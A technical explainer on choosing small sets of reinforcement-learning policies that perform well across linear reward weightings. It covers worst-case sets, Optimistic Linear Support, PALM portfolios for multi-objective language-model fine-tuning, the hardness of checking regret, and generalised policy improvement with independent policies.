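### The shape of the weight set

So far W has been the unit ball. A box that lets each weight range from −1 to 1 gives a very different result, even though both sets contain every direction, because rescaling rewards affects which one is the worst. Zahavy and colleagues write that choosing the ball isn't restrictive, since it contains every direction and rescaling a reward doesn't change which policy is optimal, but this argument doesn't account for the change in the worst reward.

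With non-negative features, lowering a weight never raises the value of any policy. In the box, all the weights can be −1 at the same time, so (−1, …, −1) is a worst-case reward for every set of policies. The loop trains one policy for it and stops. In the ball, making one weight more negative limits how negative the others can be, so the worst-case reward depends on the policies already in the set and changes as the set grows. Zahavy and colleagues attribute the diversity of their policies to this trade-off and note that it doesn't hold for the box.

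Here are the best worst-case values for the four routes under three weight sets:

| Allowed weights | Worst-case reward | Best worst-case value | Routes that achieve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length at most 1 | (−0.8, −0.6) | −6 | Outdoor and shortcut |
| Each between −1 and 1 | (−1, −1) | −8 | Shortcut |
| Non-negative, with sum 1 | (0.923, 0.077) | 9.23 | Indoor and detour |

The available routes are the same in each row, but the first and last rows select none of the same ones. The robot needs quick routes if the owner might dislike both kinds of time, but long ones if the weights can't be negative, because more time is then never worse. A developer should therefore choose W to match the rewards that could actually occur, since choosing it for mathematical convenience can change which policies the agent has.

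In an appendix, Zahavy and colleagues test adding the condition that the weights in the ball sum to zero. This rules out the reward that penalises every feature equally. In their grid experiment, the loop then reached its best value in two iterations instead of three, and the policies concentrated more on particular items.

### Apprenticeship learning without an expert

In apprenticeship learning, an agent watches an expert but doesn't see the expert's reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004) proposed finding a policy whose return vector is as close as possible to the expert's, ψ_E. Such a policy earns almost as much as the expert under any reward in the unit ball. At each step, their algorithm trains a policy on the weights ψ_E − x, where x is the return vector of a mixture of the policies found so far.

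If there is no expert, we can set ψ_E to zero. The goal is then to find the policy with the shortest return vector, and each step trains on the weights −x. Zahavy and colleagues point out that this problem can be solved with the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which moves x part of the way towards each new return vector. The loop recomputes the point of the whole hull nearest to the origin. Starting from the same x, it gets at least as close to the origin as Frank–Wolfe after training one more policy, because the hull contains the line segment along which Frank–Wolfe would move.

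If the apprentice also recomputes the best mixture after every training run, as Wolfe's method does, then x = c\* and both procedures train on the same reward up to scale. If they also start from the same policy, they find the same policies, apart from ties. Zahavy and colleagues write that the policies from the two procedures are not directly connected because the rewards they maximise are essentially different, which therefore seems too strong.

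An apprentice, by contrast, draws one policy from the mixture without seeing the reward. By the minimax argument, this does not lower its worst-case performance, but it can greatly lower its performance under a typical reward.

### The grid experiments

Zahavy and colleagues tested the loop in a 10 × 10 grid where an agent starts in a random cell and picks up items. Each of the four item types had its own indicator feature, and a fifth feature marked cells without an item. In each round they trained a policy for 500,000 steps, then ran it for another 500,000 to estimate its return vector.

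The worst-case value rose with each added policy and reached the limit of −1/√5 in three iterations. This is fewer than the five policies that Carathéodory's theorem allows for, since one policy can divide its time between several features. The policies also behaved differently. For example, one went only to empty cells, and another collected two particular types of item.

For a version with ten features, they compared the loop with two simpler ways of choosing what to train on. One rewarded a single feature each round, taking the features in turn, and the other used random weight vectors of length 1. The worst-case value improved under all three methods. The loop clearly did best, but it had an advantage because it optimises this measure.

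A second comparison was less favourable to it by design. They drew 500 test rewards uniformly from the unit ball, recorded each set's average value over them, and repeated the whole procedure with 10 random seeds. The loop did better here too:

| Average value over the test rewards | Policies the loop needed | Policies the baselines needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 7 and 9 |

Zahavy and colleagues call this result "a bit surprising", because the algorithm isn't designed to optimize the average. They acknowledge that the gain in value for a given number of policies may look small, and that some users might prefer the simpler baselines. They reply that finding the worst-case reward takes little computation compared with training a policy on it. Needing about half as many policies substantially reduces the number of training runs.

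### Six simulated bodies

The other experiments used six bodies from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated physics tasks. The features were the positions and velocities the agent observes, and their number ranged from three for the pendulum to 24 for the walker. The agent never saw the suite's own rewards. Each policy trained for two million steps on a worst-case reward, and the results cover 10 seeds.

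The worst-case value again rose as the set grew. The cheetah, hopper and walker learned various movements and postures, including some the researchers labelled "yoga poses". The acrobot, pendulum and fish have simpler bodies and learned simpler movements, such as balancing the pendulum up or down.

These results show that the loop can run with neural networks and continuous movement, and that it produces visibly different behaviour. They are weaker evidence that it chooses policies better than other methods do, because the comparison with the baselines used only the grid.

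### Why the average can improve too

The result on random rewards can be explained geometrically. For any weight vector w of length 1, the set-max values under w and −w add up to the width of the hull C in the direction of w. If all directions are equally likely, a set's average value is therefore half the average width of its hull. Policies that widen C in many directions raise this average.

A single policy has a hull of zero width, so its average value is 0. The loop then adds an optimal policy for the reward where the first does worst, which tends to widen the hull a lot. It also never adds a policy already in the set, whereas a random reward, or a reward for one feature, can easily lead to a policy nearly the same as an earlier one.

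We can compute the averages for the four routes:

| Stored routes | Average value | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|
| Indoor | 0 | −10 |
| Indoor, outdoor | 4.50 | −7.07 |
| Indoor, outdoor, shortcut | 4.55 | −6 |
| Indoor, outdoor, detour | 5.63 | −7.07 |
| Outdoor, shortcut (the active routes) | 3.18 | −6 |

Adding "outdoor" greatly improves both worst-case and average performance. Adding "shortcut" then improves the worst case but hardly changes the average, which "detour" would have raised much more. Discarding the inactive route lowers average performance substantially without affecting the worst case. The first few rounds are therefore likely to produce good average performance too, but there is no guarantee that this continues in later rounds.

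Alegre and colleagues saw a similar pattern with a simulated two-joint robot arm with four possible targets. For the first six iterations, the worst-case algorithm had the highest hypervolume, a standard measure of how much of the space of outcomes a set covers. It then settled on a set that was suboptimal for the test rewards, while their own method solved the problem after five iterations. Their weights were non-negative and summed to 1, so this wasn't a test on the unit ball.

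### What the tests leave out

None of Zahavy and colleagues' experiments measures regret. Their test on 500 rewards still ranks the methods by average regret, because every method is tested on the same rewards and so has the same average optimal value. But without knowing that optimal value, we can't tell whether an average of 0.1 is close to the best possible or far below it. We also can't tell from the average how large the largest regret is.

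The largest regret can depend on the random first reward. When the loop starts from "indoor", the robot ends up without "detour", and its largest regret is 7.78. If the first reward had favoured both kinds of time, the loop would have started from "detour" and then added "shortcut" and "outdoor". The worst-case value would still be −6, but the largest regret would be 4.47. In a later comparison, Alver and Precup also found that the algorithm was sensitive to its starting weights, and its sets did not consistently cover all the test tasks.

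Later work has tended to change the objective. Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) made diversity an explicit goal with Diverse Successive Policies, which searches for policies that have different return vectors but are all near-optimal for one given reward. *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (2025) keeps the linear rewards and studies which base policies an agent should learn if it will combine them.

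## Choosing policies that are near-optimal for every weighting of known features

To keep regret small for every reward, a developer has to compare each candidate set's value with the optimal value v\*(w). The worst-case loop never makes this comparison. Although there are infinitely many rewards, finitely many policies can cover them all because a policy usually stays optimal over a range of weights.

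From here on, the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, as in most work on multiple objectives. This leaves out rewards that penalise a feature. Yang shows how to include them by adding, for each feature, a second one that falls when the original rises. Putting weight on the second feature then penalises the original, but this doubles the number of features.

### One policy for a range of weights

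Suppose a harvesting robot makes one trip through an orchard each day. The two features are baskets of apples and baskets of pears, and their weights, x and 1 − x, are relative prices. The robot can choose from five trips, with average harvests of (10, 0), (8, 6), (4, 9), (2, 9.8) and (0, 10).

The value of each trip is a straight line in x. For example, (8, 6) is worth 8x + 6(1 − x) = 6 + 2x. The optimal value v\* is the highest of the five lines at each x, so its graph is a chain of straight pieces whose slope rises from left to right. This makes v\* convex and piecewise linear. Each piece belongs to one trip:

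| Trip | Apple weights x for which it is optimal |
|---|---|
| (0, 10) | 0 to 0.09 |
| (2, 9.8) | 0.09 to 0.29 |
| (4, 9) | 0.29 to 0.43 |
| (8, 6) | 0.43 to 0.75 |
| (10, 0) | 0.75 to 1 |

With more features, the lines become planes and the ranges become polygons, or their equivalents in higher dimensions. Their number is still finite because there are finitely many deterministic policies.

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* defines a *convex coverage set* as a set of policies, each optimal for at least one weighting, that includes an optimal policy for every weighting. If two policies tie, the set needs only one of them. In the orchard, the set must include all five trips, but fewer are enough if a little regret is acceptable.

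### Optimistic Linear Support

Diederik Roijers and colleagues developed a method for building these sets called Optimistic Linear Support (OLS). Like the worst-case loop, it trains one policy at a time and uses the policies found so far to decide which reward to train on next. It begins by training a policy for each extreme weighting, with all the weight on one feature, and then repeats these steps:

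1. Find the *corner weights*, where the graph of the set-max value V changes slope because a different stored policy becomes the best one.
2. For each corner weight, compute an optimistic upper bound on the optimal value. The bound minus V is the largest possible gap there.
3. Train a policy at the corner weight with the largest possible gap, and add it to the set if it improves on V.
4. Stop when no remaining corner weight has a possible gap above ε.

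Checking the corner weights is enough to find the largest regret. Between neighbouring corner weights, the same stored policy is best, so V is a straight line. The optimal value v\* is convex, and a convex function minus a straight line is still convex, so the regret v\* − V is largest at one end of the interval. The same reasoning works with more features. Alegre and colleagues credit this result to Cheng (1988).

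The upper bound comes from the training runs already completed. If the optimal value at some weighting w′ is known, no undiscovered policy can exceed it there. At a new weighting w, the most that an undiscovered policy could earn is therefore the solution of a linear program:

maximise w·ψ, subject to w′·ψ ≤ v\*(w′) for every weighting w′ already solved

Here is how OLS would proceed in the orchard with ε = 0.5, without knowing the five trips in advance:

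| Training run | Apple weight x | Best trip | Unsolved corner weights, with largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 and 0 | (10, 0) and (0, 10) | 0.5 (gap 5) |
| 3 | 0.5 | (8, 6) | 0.333 (gap 1.33), 0.75 (gap 1) |
| 4 | 0.333 | (4, 9) | 0.75 (gap 1), 0.2 (gap 0.4), 0.429 (gap 0.29) |
| 5 | 0.75 | No improvement | 0.2 (gap 0.4), 0.429 (gap 0.29) |

After two runs, the robot can earn 5 at equal prices. The only known limit on other trips is that none brings back more than 10 baskets of either fruit, so the bound is 10 and the possible gap is 5. The third run finds (8, 6), worth 7. This also lowers the bounds at other prices. At x = 0.75, for instance, no trip can be worth more than 8.5, and the robot can already earn 7.5.

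After the fifth run, the largest possible gap is 0.4, so OLS stops with four trips. It has missed (2, 9.8), which is worth 8.24 at x = 0.2, where the best stored trip is worth 8, so the actual largest regret is 0.24.

The set is ε-optimal but not the smallest possible, because the three trips (10, 0), (8, 6) and (2, 9.8) have a maximum regret of only 0.29. OLS could not have found this smaller set by discarding trips at the end, because it never trained (2, 9.8).

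For the robot to have zero regret, OLS would need nine runs. Five find the five trips, and four confirm that nothing is better at the corner weights between them. In general, Alegre and colleagues report that the number of runs is at most proportional to the size of the coverage set plus its number of corner weights, and that if each training run gets within ε of optimal, the final set is ε-optimal.

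*Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (2023) proves that a related method must finish, because finitely many policies can create only finitely many corner weights. But for a fixed number of features d, n stored policies can have on the order of n^⌊d/2⌋ corner weights, which is n² for four features and n⁵ for ten.

Accepting some regret can save a lot of computation. For teams of agents that have to coordinate, Roijers, Whiteson and Oliehoek (2015) report in *Computing Convex Coverage Sets for Faster Multi-objective Coordination* that their linear-support method can find an ε-optimal set in a fraction of the runtime. *Error-Bounded Approximation of Pareto Fronts in Robot Planning Problems* (2022) uses a similar strategy. Its algorithm divides the weights into neighbourhoods, uses a linear program to bound the regret in each, and adds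 the weighting with the largest bound.

### How the number of policies grows with precision

An agent that can vary its behaviour continuously may need infinitely many policies for zero regret. Suppose it takes one step of length 1 in any direction, and the two features are its displacements east and north. The achievable region is then a disc of radius 1. The weights can again be positive or negative, and the weight vector has length at most 1.

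If the reward favours one direction and the agent steps at an angle θ from it, the agent earns cos θ instead of 1. Each policy therefore has a regret of at most ε for rewards within an angle of arccos(1 − ε) on either side, and the agent needs enough policies to cover the whole circle:

n ≥ π / arccos(1 − ε)

Evenly spaced directions achieve this. Seven policies keep regret below 0.1, and 23 keep it below 0.01. Keeping regret below a small ε takes about 2.2/√ε policies, so reducing regret by a factor of ten takes about 3.2 times as many. Under the worst-case criterion, two policies that step in opposite directions are enough to reach the best possible value, 0.

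The cost of precision rises steeply with the number of features. For a ball in three dimensions, each policy covers a fraction ε/2 of all directions, so the agent needs at least 20 policies for ε = 0.1 and 200 for ε = 0.01. In d dimensions, the number grows in proportion to:

ε^(−(d−1)/2)

By a standard result in convex geometry, a number of policies of this order is enough for any convex region of a given size, not just a ball. It is also necessary if the region's boundary is smooth and curved everywhere. With ten features, reducing regret by a factor of ten can take over 30,000 times as many policies. In a finite problem, the growth stops once the agent has a policy for every corner of the region.

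### PALM's grid of weights

These rates are discouraging for language models because each policy may need its own fine-tuning run. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim et al.) proposes PALM (Portfolio of Aligned LLMs), an algorithm that limits the number of policies in advance by testing only a finite grid of weights. It then tries to train as few of those policies as possible and discards any that are unnecessary.

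The grid has to represent small weights accurately. A uniform grid with a spacing of 0.1 represents the weights (0.95, 0.05) by (0.9, 0.1), which doubles the importance of the second objective. Spacing the weights by a constant percentage avoids this but needs many points near zero. To come within 10% of a weight of 0.01, a grid needs a point within 0.001 of it. PALM uses percentage steps down to a small floor α and then a jump to zero.

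To build the grid, PALM gives one objective a weight of 1 and picks each of the other weights from a fixed list. It does this for each objective in turn and rescales every vector to sum to 1. With a floor of 0.2 and steps of 40%, the list is 0, 0.2, 0.28, 0.39, 0.55, 0.77 and 1. For two objectives, this produces the 13 weight vectors that Kim and colleagues use in one of their experiments. A list of m numbers produces mᵈ − (m − 1)ᵈ vectors for d objectives.

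### Lazy search and pruning

A policy trained for one weighting often does well for neighbouring ones, so training a policy at every grid point would be wasteful. For each point, PALM records the best value earned by any policy found so far and an upper bound on the optimal value. It skips points where the gap between these numbers is within a tolerance. Of the remaining points, it trains a policy at the one whose gap exceeds the tolerance by the most, then updates both numbers across the grid.

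One of PALM's upper bounds uses the convexity of v\*. In the orchard, x = 0.75 is halfway between 0.5 and 1, where the optimal values are 7 and 10, so the optimal value at 0.75 is at most their average, 8.5. OLS gets the same bound from its linear program, by linear programming duality. The bound still holds with the penalty for deviating from a reference model, because the penalty doesn't depend on the weights. PALM's other two bounds use limits on the size of the rewards and the penalty, which ensure that a small change in the weights changes a policy's value only slightly.

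When the search ends, PALM lists the grid points that each policy covers and searches for a small group of policies that together cover every point. Kim and colleagues solve this set cover problem approximately with the standard greedy algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the policy that covers the most points not yet covered. In the experiments, this step kept about half of the trained policies or fewer.

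### The bound on error and size

Kim and colleagues prove that if training is exact and the optimal values are non-negative, PALM's portfolio satisfies the following for every weighting w, including those between grid points:

best value in the portfolio ≥ (1 − 2μ)·v\*(w) − 3dαR − 2μF

number of policies ≤ d·(2 + (6/μ)·ln(1/α))^(d−1)

R is the largest total of the absolute expected rewards that any policy attains across the d objectives, and F is the largest penalty. The parameter μ sets the percentage error, which the theorem splits equally among the grid, the search and the pruning.

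The proof compares two weightings that are close in every coordinate. Switching from one to the other changes any policy's value by at most a small amount ξ. The policy trained for the first weighting may lose up to ξ, and the best policy for the second may gain up to ξ, so under the second weighting the trained policy is at most 2ξ worse than the best one. Every weighting is close enough to a grid point for this argument to apply, and errors from search and pruning add to the 2ξ.

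Here is the size bound with μ = 0.3 and α = 0.1, beside the size of the corresponding grid and the bound for a stricter guarantee:

| Objectives | Size bound, μ = 0.3 and α = 0.1 | Points in the grid | Size bound for a shortfall of at most 10% of v\* plus 0.1R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96 | 53 | 987 |
| 3 | 6,927 | 2,107 | About 881,000 |

Even the first bound is large, and its error guarantee is weak. With two objectives and no penalty, the portfolio's value is at least 0.4v\* − 0.6R. Since v\* is never more than R, this lower bound is never positive when R is above zero, so every policy satisfies it if the rewards are non-negative. A sharper inequality in the proof gives at best 0.7v\* − 0.4R, which is positive only when v\* exceeds 57% of R. A developer who wants a useful guarantee from the theorem therefore has to accept a much larger size bound.

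### Tests on language models

In practice the portfolios were much smaller. Kim and colleagues tested PALM on four tasks:

- RLVR-GSM uses mathematics problems. Its two rewards are for helpfulness and for brevity, with no brevity reward for a wrong answer. They fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with three billion parameters, for each weighting.
- Safety Alignment has one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, with Alpaca-7B as the language model.
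- Helpful Assistants has reward models for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, with LLaMA-2 7B.
- HelpSteer uses a reward model with 19 dimensions, from which they chose four that overlapped little: coherence, safety, code readability and a score called Prometheus. For each weighting, they trained a small add-on to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

For Safety Alignment and Helpful Assistants, they combined existing single-objective models during text generation. Each policy is then a choice of weights for combining the models and needs no training of its own.

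They compared PALM with two portfolios of the same size, one using evenly spaced weights and the other random weights. The gaps below are the largest percentage shortfalls over a set of test weightings, relative to a policy optimised separately for each one:

| Task | Policies kept | Policies PALM optimised | PALM's gap | Even spacing | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR-GSM | 3 | 6–13 | 2.3% | 4.5% | 6.4% |
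| Safety Alignment | 4 | 8 | 0.04% | 1.0% | 53% |
| Helpful Assistants | 6 | 14 | Below 0.01% | 1.0% | 26% |
| HelpSteer | 5 | 11–12 | 6.8% | 14.6% | 41% |

The HelpSteer grid had 14,911 points, so the lazy search avoided over 99.9% of the possible training runs. PALM's lead was less consistent with very small portfolios. With two policies on Safety Alignment, its percentage gap was about the same as that of even spacing, but its absolute gap was nearly twice as large.

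An example from Safety Alignment suggests why spacing weights evenly can waste a policy. When Kim and colleagues asked whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun, the policies for weights (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) gave almost the same answer, that it isn't wrong. PALM chose (0.70, 0.30) instead of the midpoint, and that policy answered that people generally consider it wrong.

Each baseline optimised only as many policies as it kept, which favours PALM in the comparison. With three or more objectives, the "even" baseline selects randomly from an evenly spaced grid. This randomness may explain why its gap on Helpful Assistants rose from 4.5% with four policies to 13.7% with five.

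In a fairer test, an evenly spaced grid used the same lazy search and pruning as PALM. It matched PALM on Safety Alignment with three and four policies. On Helpful Assistants with five policies, its gap was 4.1%, compared with 0.02% for PALM. So the search and pruning seem to account for much of PALM's advantage on some tasks, and the hybrid grid adds to it on others.

Kim and colleagues also scored the HelpSteer portfolios on all 19 reward dimensions. The gaps grew only moderately, probably because many of the rewards are correlated. They also prove a related bound on the number of policies needed when users care about at most S of the d objectives. For fixed S, this number grows polynomially with d instead of exponentially.

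The theorem bounds the portfolio's size for a given tolerance, but the experiments fixed the size at three to six policies and measured the gap. These small portfolios therefore don't show that the theorem's bound is hundreds of times too high. Kim and colleagues also tuned the search and pruning tolerances without enforcing all the theorem's conditions, so its guarantee may not hold for these portfolios. They measured the gaps at only 20 to 200 weightings per task, so the largest gap could be higher than they reported.

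### Preferences with a single parameter

Portfolios can be much smaller when one number describes the preference. Kim and colleagues' study of the health programme considers p-means, a family of welfare functions that includes the average across groups (p = 1), the geometric mean (p = 0) and the outcome of the worst-off group (p = −∞). Their algorithm starts at a low p, trains a policy, and searches for a higher p up to which that policy still achieves a fraction α of the optimum. It then trains the next policy at that higher p, repeating until p reaches 1. The number of policies is at most of order ln κ / ln(1/α), where κ is the ratio of the largest possible reward to the smallest. This bound doesn't depend on the number of groups. In tests on health calls, disaster relief and a simulated taxi, no portfolio had more than ten policies. Seven policies for the health programme reached essentially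 100% of the optimum at every p they checked, though finding them took 69 optimisations. A heuristic that needed less computation reached 99% with seven policies.

### Why near-optimality is hard to check

A developer may want to know how good a given set of policies is. The worst-case value is easy to compute because minimising V is a convex problem. The largest regret, the maximum of v\* − V, is harder to compute. This difference of two convex functions can have many local maxima, and finding the highest may require solving a planning problem for each of a huge number of corner weights.

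Yang proves how hard this can be for a related kind of set, the *first-action menu*, which contains first actions rather than whole policies. The agent commits to the menu before it knows the reward. Once it learns the reward, it picks a first action from the menu and plans the rest freely.

Checking whether a menu's regret is within a tolerance below 1 is coNP-complete, even when every step is deterministic and adds at most one unit of one feature. A single plan that the menu can't match well enough proves that the menu fails, but there may be no short proof that a menu passes. No known algorithm can check every case in polynomial time.

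The proof turns a logical formula into a planning problem with two first actions. One leads to every true-or-false setting of the formula's variables, and the other leads only to settings that make the formula true. Each setting is a separate corner of the achievable region, and under some reward it scores at least 1 higher than every other setting. A menu with only the second action therefore has zero regret exactly when the formula is true for all 2ᴰ settings of its D variables. Finding the smallest adequate menu is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, so most computer scientists believe it is harder than checking a given menu.

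A menu can be far smaller than a set of complete policies. Suppose that after a certain first action, the agent decides separately whether to collect each of d items, and each item has its own feature. If the weights can be positive or negative, there are 2ᵈ corners, so a set with zero regret needs 2ᵈ policies. A menu needs only that first action, because the agent makes the other decisions after it knows the reward.

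Yang's hardness results are about menus, but we can show that checking a set of complete policies is also hard, even if the set contains only one policy. Suppose an agent assigns people to a red or a blue team, and each friendship between two people has its own feature. One friend adds 1 to this feature if they are on the red team and −1 if they are on the blue team, and the other friend does the opposite. The feature's total is 0 if the two friends are on the same team and 2 or −2 if they aren't.

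Suppose the stored policy puts everyone on the red team, so its return vector is zero. By the distance formula, its largest regret over the unit ball is the length of the longest achievable return vector. This length is 2√m, where m is the greatest number of friendships that any assignment can split. Computing the regret is therefore NP-hard, because finding m is the maximum cut problem. The policy's worst-case value is still easy to find, since its return is 0 for every reward, and planning for any known reward is easy because the agent can choose each person's team separately.

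Testing a few rewards isn't a safe substitute for checking them all. In one of Yang's examples, an agent keeps options with feature totals (0, 0) and (0, 4) and drops (1, 2). Each weight can range from −1 to 1. At each corner of this box of weights, one of the remaining options is optimal, but with weights (1, 0), the dropped option is worth 1 and the others are worth 0.

Checking a menu is easier with few features. If each step adds at most one unit of one feature, Yang's method checks a menu in polynomial time for any fixed number of features. Finding the smallest menu remains NP-complete with two or more features.

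Even two features can make zero regret impractical if they can take arbitrary values. Yang points to shortest-path problems in which the number of corners grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem, and a set with zero regret needs a policy for each corner. Tolerating a small regret avoids the need for so many policies. If we scale the two features so that no return vector is longer than 1, some set with on the order of 1/√ε policies is ε-optimal, however many corners the region has.

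## Getting by with fewer policies by combining them

So far the agent has mostly picked one stored policy and followed it to the end. Under generalised policy improvement (GPI), it chooses again in every state. With exact scores, GPI never does worse than set-max, so an ε-optimal set stays ε-optimal, and a smaller set may be enough.

### Why switching never hurts

Suppose the agent uses GPI for k steps, then follows whichever stored policy is best from the state it has reached. With k = 0, this is the set-max rule. Raising k by one never lowers the value, for these reasons:

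1. Let i be the best stored policy from the state the agent reaches after k steps. GPI considers every action under every stored policy, including i's own next action, so the highest score is at least the value of following i.
2. That score assumes the agent follows one stored policy from the next state onwards. If it picks the best stored policy for that state instead, it does at least as well.

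As k grows, discounting makes the rewards after step k negligible, so the value approaches that of using GPI at every step. GPI is therefore at least as good as set-max from every state and for every reward.

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues also allow for errors in the stored action values. If each value is off by at most δ, GPI can do worse than the best stored policy by at most 2δ/(1 − γ), which is 20δ for γ = 0.9. Set-max chooses a policy only once, so with errors of the same size it loses at most 2δ, which gives it the stronger guarantee when estimates are poor.

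GPI also needs ψᵢ(s, a) for every state and action, whereas set-max needs only one return vector per policy. Inspecting the stored policies in advance doesn't necessarily show how their combination behaves.

### Gains and misses in the corridor

In the coffee-and-food corridor, GPI let an agent with only "coffee only" and "food only" collect both items when each was worth 1. Here is how the same pair does under two other rewards:

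| Reward weights (coffee, food) | Set-max value | GPI value | Optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 2.7 | 3.187 | 3.356 |
| (−0.669, −0.743) | −0.669 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, GPI beats both stored policies but misses the optimum. Moving left scores 1 + 3 × 0.729 = 3.187, because "food only" fetches the food after the agent has picked up the coffee. Moving right scores only 2.7, because neither stored policy would fetch both items from there. The agent therefore goes left, although fetching the food first and then the coffee would earn 3.356.

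A second round of improvement would fix this. If the agent worked out the return vectors of its own GPI behaviour and added them to the set, moving right would score 3.356. But this behaviour depends on w, so the agent would have to plan again after learning the reward.

In the second row, fetching either item carries a penalty, but both stored policies fetch one. A delayed penalty counts for less, so the agent steps into the empty cell and stays there, choosing each action as if it would fetch the coffee afterwards. Because it never fetches either item, it earns 0, which is the optimal value.

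Over the whole unit ball, GPI reduces this pair's largest regret from 0.669 to about 0.111, which occurs when food is worth nearly six times as much as coffee.

The gain is even larger in the choice among four outcomes, where storing only the uniformly random policy gives zero regret because the agent scores each outcome separately and takes the best. But with GPI, the agent considers only one new action before returning to a stored policy. Suppose the corridor agent has stored only "neither" and wants the food. The food is two moves away and "neither" would stop after the first, so all three first moves score 0 and the agent has no reason to move towards the food.

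### One policy per feature

Alver and Precup propose that an agent that will combine policies should store one for each feature, provided that the features are *independent*. They call features independent if each one is either 0 or a fixed positive number at every step, and is 0 on the first step whatever the agent does. For each feature, there must also be a route from every starting state that collects everything counting towards that feature and nothing counting towards the others.

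The policies are independent if policy i collects feature i and leaves the others at 0. To train policy i, the agent uses a reward with a positive weight on feature i and negative weights on the rest. With n features, this takes n training runs.

They prove that if transitions are deterministic, GPI with these n policies earns the highest possible undiscounted total for every weight vector of length 1. The proof uses the fact that policy i's return vector has only one non-zero entry, so its value is wᵢ times the amount of feature i it collects. An agent that follows the highest score collects the wanted features one after another and avoids the unwanted ones.

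If the agent can collect any combination of ten items, set-max needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies for zero regret, while combining policies would require only ten.

### Testing the conditions

The theorem also requires that collecting one feature never puts another out of reach. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors that lock behind it. Items A and B are some way behind the left door, and item C is behind the right. The agent can collect any one item without the others, so the features are independent.

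Now let A and B be worth 1 each and C worth 1.5. Going left scores 1, because no stored policy collects both A and B. Going right scores 1.5, so the agent goes right, although it could have earned 2. This contradicts the proof's conclusion that GPI collects every feature with a positive weight. The problem doesn't arise in an open grid with enough time to reach everything.

The other conditions matter too:

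- **Deterministic transitions.** If the agent can slip, a policy that fetches food may land on coffee by accident, so it can't promise to leave coffee alone. Alver and Precup's method tolerated some of this in practice. With slip probabilities of 0.125 and 0.25, the independent policies still did better than the alternatives they tested.
- **Separate features.** If the coffee lay between the agent and the food, the agent couldn't fetch food alone and an independent pair wouldn't exist.
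- **No discounting.** With weights (1, 3), fetching the coffee first and fetching the food first both have an undiscounted total of 4. The theorem therefore counts GPI's choice in the corridor as optimal, even though the agent waits longer for the more valuable item.

Alver and Precup acknowledge that their measure ignores how long success takes. They argue that guaranteeing a fully optimal GPI policy would in general require a policy for each of the infinitely many weight vectors. This is too pessimistic for finite problems, where a finite convex coverage set is enough.

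Alegre and colleagues tested the independent policies with a discount factor of 0.95, in the environment with four rooms and three types of object. The policies did poorly, and Alegre and colleagues think discounting is the reason. Another possible reason is that the features aren't strictly independent, since all three equal 1 at the goal cell where the episode ends. A policy trained to avoid two of the features may also avoid the goal, even though the goal is worth at least as much as any single object under the test weights.

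### The item-collection experiments

Alver and Precup ran their tests on the 10 × 10 item grid, with red and green items in random places and 50 moves per episode. They trained policies on five weight vectors and ran GPI with various subsets of these policies. They tested on 17 evenly spaced rewards, leaving out those that penalise both types of item, and averaged 10 runs of 1,000 episodes for each reward.

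| Weights used to train the stored policies | Performance with GPI |
|---|---|
| (−0.707, 0.707) and (0.707, −0.707), the independent pair | Good on all the test rewards |
| (0, 1) and (1, 0) | Poor when one type is wanted and the other unwanted |
| (0.707, 0.707) | Poor in the same cases |
| The independent pair plus one, two or three of the other policies | No better than the independent pair |

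Earlier work on successor features usually uses the pair in the second row. A policy trained on (0, 1) gets no reward or penalty for items of the first type, so it picks them up whenever they are on its path. If those items turn out to be harmful, the agent has no stored policy that collects the second type while avoiding them. Training with negative weights produces such a policy.

The independent pair also helped with two tasks that no single weight vector describes. The agent had to collect all items of one type before the other in the first task, and whichever type was more common in the second. Alver and Precup trained a second-level policy to pick one of five weight vectors in each state, and GPI then turned that vector into an action. The second-level policy learned faster and achieved better final results with the independent pair than with the usual pair. With the independent pair,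 it matched the final performance of DQN, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, trained directly on each task.

In another test, the reward changed every 500,000 steps and the agent had to infer the new weights from experience. The independent pair again transferred better than the usual pair. DQN sometimes did very badly on rewards it had already learned, because it had since trained on others.

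### Why the worst-case sets did badly

Alver and Precup also compared their pair with sets from three other methods:

- the worst-case algorithm from Zahavy and colleagues
- Diverse Successive Policies, in a version that trains each new policy on minus the average return vector of the earlier ones
- DIAYN, which trains policies to behave so differently that a classifier can tell them apart (here from the features they collect)

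None of the three consistently covered all the test rewards. Alver and Precup attribute this to the worst-case algorithm's sensitivity to its starting weights, but we can be more specific about the cause.

In this grid the agent can avoid every item. A policy that collects nothing already has a worst-case value of 0 over the unit ball, which is the best possible, as with "neither" in the corridor. The worst-case loop therefore stops once it has added such a policy.

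The loop also tends to find this policy early. Item totals are never negative, so c\*, the point of the hull closest to the origin, has no negative entries, and the worst-case reward −c\*/|c\*| has no positive entries. If the set's policies all collect some of both types, the next reward penalises both, and the best response is to collect nothing. After the first reward, which is random, the loop never trains on a reward that favours one type and penalises the other.

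It can still find both independent policies by luck. Suppose the first policy collects only green items. The worst-case reward then penalises green and gives red a weight of zero. Collecting red items is therefore as good as collecting nothing, so training could produce either policy.

The paper's data fit this explanation well. An appendix lists 13 outcomes of the loop from different starting weights, and all 13 include a policy that collects nothing. That policy comes last in every listing, as we would expect if the listings follow the order of training. Only four outcomes contain both independent policies. Those four should do as well as the independent pair, since adding policies to the pair made no difference, but the published comparison averages over all the sets.

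Two of the outcomes contain four policies. With exact training the loop should stop after at most three, so errors in training or in the estimated return vectors probably also contributed.

Diverse Successive Policies has a similar limitation, because the negative of an average of non-negative vectors also has no positive entries. When Alver and Precup let it train more than two policies, the only new kind of policy it added collects nothing. DIAYN could train three policies but found only two kinds of behaviour, collecting everything and collecting nothing.

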